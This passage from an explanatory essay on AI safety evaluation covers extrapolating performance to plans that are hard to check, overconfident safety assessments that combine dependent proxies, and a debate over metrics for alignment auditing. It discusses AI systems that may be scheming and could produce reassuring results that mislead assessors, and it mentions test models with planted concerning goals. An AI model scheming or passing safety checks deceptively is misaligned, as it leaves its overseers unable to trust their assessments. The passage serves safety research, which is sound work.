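The target tasks are harder to check than any of those 400 plans. Greenblatt therefore proposes deliberately weakening the oversight a model receives in training and seeing how it performs on tasks where better oversight is available. Suppose reviewers have different amounts of time to produce the training labels, and experts then measure the success of two training methods, F and G:

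| Reviewers' time per task | Success with F | Success with G |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 56% | 30% |
| 1 hour | 59% | 46% |
| 8 hours | 60% | 62% |

G is slightly better with the most careful reviews. But on a task that would take six months to check, even an eight-hour review is superficial, so F is probably the safer choice. A test with only one level of oversight would not show this difference.

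Greenblatt would like a graph that relates performance on target tasks to how hard those tasks are to check, how long they take, how good the training oversight was, and how long the training tasks were. He doubts that anyone will be able to measure this cleanly. Laboratories could also vary the model's ability, because a weak model under weak oversight may more closely resemble a future model under human oversight.

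Task length may be the easier part. If AI systems will work unsupervised for five months, the laboratory could run a one-month test and extrapolate by a factor of only five. At 50 times human speed, a month's work would equal about four years of human work. But for conceptual research, people might need months or years to judge the results.

Extrapolating to tasks that are harder to check is much less certain. Suppose the 400 plans from method C include 100 at each of four levels of difficulty, according to how long an expert needs to check one. Let d be the number of times this checking time has quadrupled from 15 minutes. The laboratory fits two curves to the results:

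- a steady decline, 67 − 5d
- an accelerating decline, 65 − 1.5d²

| Time to check a plan | Measured success | Steady decline | Accelerating decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 66% | 67% | 65% |
| 1 hour | 63% | 62% | 63.5% |
| 4 hours | 58% | 57% | 59% |
| 16 hours | 52% | 52% | 51.5% |
| 256 hours | Not measured | 42% | 27.5% |
| 1,024 hours | Not measured | 37% | 11% |

Both curves come within 1 point of every result, well within each result's standard error of about 5 points. Yet for plans that take about six months to check, one curve predicts more than three times as many successes as the other, and more tests of easy plans would do little to resolve this difference.

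Choosing between the curves would take fewer expert hours with much harder plans than with slightly harder ones. At 64 hours per plan, their predictions differ by 6 points, and separating them by two standard errors would take about 270 plans and over 17,000 hours of expert work. At 256 hours, they differ by 14.5 points, so about 43 plans and 11,000 hours would be enough. Both calculations assume that one of the two curves is right, but performance could also drop suddenly once experts can no longer recognise errors, and the same experts could not check this.

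### Ten reassuring results with one shared assumption

A laboratory will usually combine several proxies before it draws a conclusion. Bowkis and colleagues argue that the combined conclusion can be badly overconfident even when every individual result is sound. They focus on overall safety assessments, which estimate the probability that the next AI system is not scheming. Someone has to judge how relevant each proxy is and how much the pieces of evidence depend on each other. Both judgments are fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise, as is steering a body of research.

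Ten papers could each provide evidence that the next system is not scheming, yet all be misleading for the same reason if they rely on the same theory of how AI systems behave.

A calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose the initial probability of scheming is 20%, which is odds of 1 to 4. Each paper reports a reassuring result that is twice as likely if the system is not scheming. If the results are independent, the odds fall to

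(1/4) × (1/2)¹⁰ = 1/4,096,

or a probability of about 0.02%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case a scheming system would produce reassuring results just as often as an honest one. The odds are then

(1/4) × [0.9 × (1/2)¹⁰ + 0.1] ≈ 0.025,

or a probability of about 2.5%. This is roughly 100 times higher, although no paper has reported anything false. Further papers based on the same theory could never bring the probability below 2.4%.

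Bowkis and colleagues expect the problem to be worse when AI systems do the research. Copies of one model share training and data, and can produce more papers than people can compare carefully. Models also share many of their mistakes, as the studies of agreement found. Reviewers who compare papers in pairs may miss some dependencies. A laboratory could base its assessment on a few key papers, but it would then have to trust whoever selected them.

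In most of science, later work corrects such errors, but Bowkis and colleagues argue that an overconfident safety assessment could lead a developer to deploy a dangerous system before anyone finds the mistake. A poor choice of harness is easier to reverse, so their warning applies most strongly when a laboratory plans to hand over important decisions because its proxies look good. Bowkis and colleagues do not measure how often these errors occur. They suggest testing whether AI systems can accurately predict sets of related events, which would measure part of the skill needed to combine dependent evidence.

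### Whether a poor metric is worse than none

Researchers disagree about how much a field should rely on imperfect metrics. In *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science*, Marks (2025) proposed a metric for research on alignment auditing, which looks for concerning goals or behaviour in AI systems. An AI agent investigates models in which researchers have planted such problems, and a new tool counts as progress if it helps the agent find more of them. Marks argued that without such a metric, researchers struggle to tell which approaches work and defer too much to a few prominent people.

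Richard Ngo objected in the comments that "bad metrics are worse than no metrics" because they lead people astray. He argued that major scientific advances change which questions matter, so nobody can specify in advance what those advances should improve. Before Darwin, for example, it would have been very hard to predict which problems in biology a theory of evolution would solve. Ngo wanted young researchers to learn to understand AI systems for themselves instead of optimising a number someone else had chosen.

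Marks replied that he strongly agreed about bad metrics. He was defending one specific proposal, not calling for metrics in general, and thought critics should explain what was wrong with it. He also argued that solving a problem nobody else can solve is a good way to show that an insight is real. His proposal still needed many more test models, and he warned that tools might work only on models with planted problems. His team had only one high-quality environment for full audits, so it had to both develop and test its agent there.

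Other commenters focused on whether the tests resembled the real problem. Greenblatt worried mainly that the tests would differ too much from the most dangerous cases for higher scores to be very useful. Fabien Roger thought most of the value lay in building good test models. He expected a tool to solve a given case almost always or almost never, so he thought a rise from 50% to 60% would matter much less than finding a tool that obviously helps.

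In the example with five elicitation methods, using the cheap test to choose a method is better than using no test. The laboratory picks E, which succeeds on 59% of plans, while the plain prompt succeeds on 40%. But the test also leads the laboratory to expect an 80% success rate, which could be worse than having no estimate if the laboratory hands over decisions it would otherwise have kept. Ngo's objection is strongest when a metric determines what researchers work on for years, because the expensive test can expose a bad method but can't reveal ideas that nobody pursued.

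### Reporting progress

The AI Security Institute describes current elicitation methods as often inconsistent and hard to transfer between models and tasks. A report of progress should therefore name the model and harness, and give enough detail for readers to judge the result for themselves. For method C, it might look like this:

| Item | What the laboratory would report |
|---|---|
| Effort spent | Five methods tried on one model, with the computation and staff time used for each and the number of versions discarded |
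| Proxy used | An AI grader's verdicts on 2,000 plans, which also guided the development of D and E |
| Evidence linking the proxy to the target tasks | Agreement with experts for A to C but not for D and E; no results for plans that take more than 16 hours to check |
| Range for the remaining gap | 0 to 55 percentage points on plans that take six months to check, under the assumptions below |

The lower end of the range is zero, which is correct if C already draws out everything the model can do on these plans. For the upper end, the laboratory assumes that the model could succeed on at most 66% of these plans, its measured rate on the easiest ones, and that C's current success rate is 11%, as the accelerating curve predicts. That puts the upper end at 55 points. If the steady curve is right, it falls to 29 points.

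The laboratory should report both figures, because reporting only one would hide an assumption it has not tested. It should also keep the range separate from its estimate of progress. On the plans experts can check, C improved on A by 20 points, with a standard error of about 3.5. The laboratory can be confident in that gain without knowing whether most of the gap on six-month plans remains.
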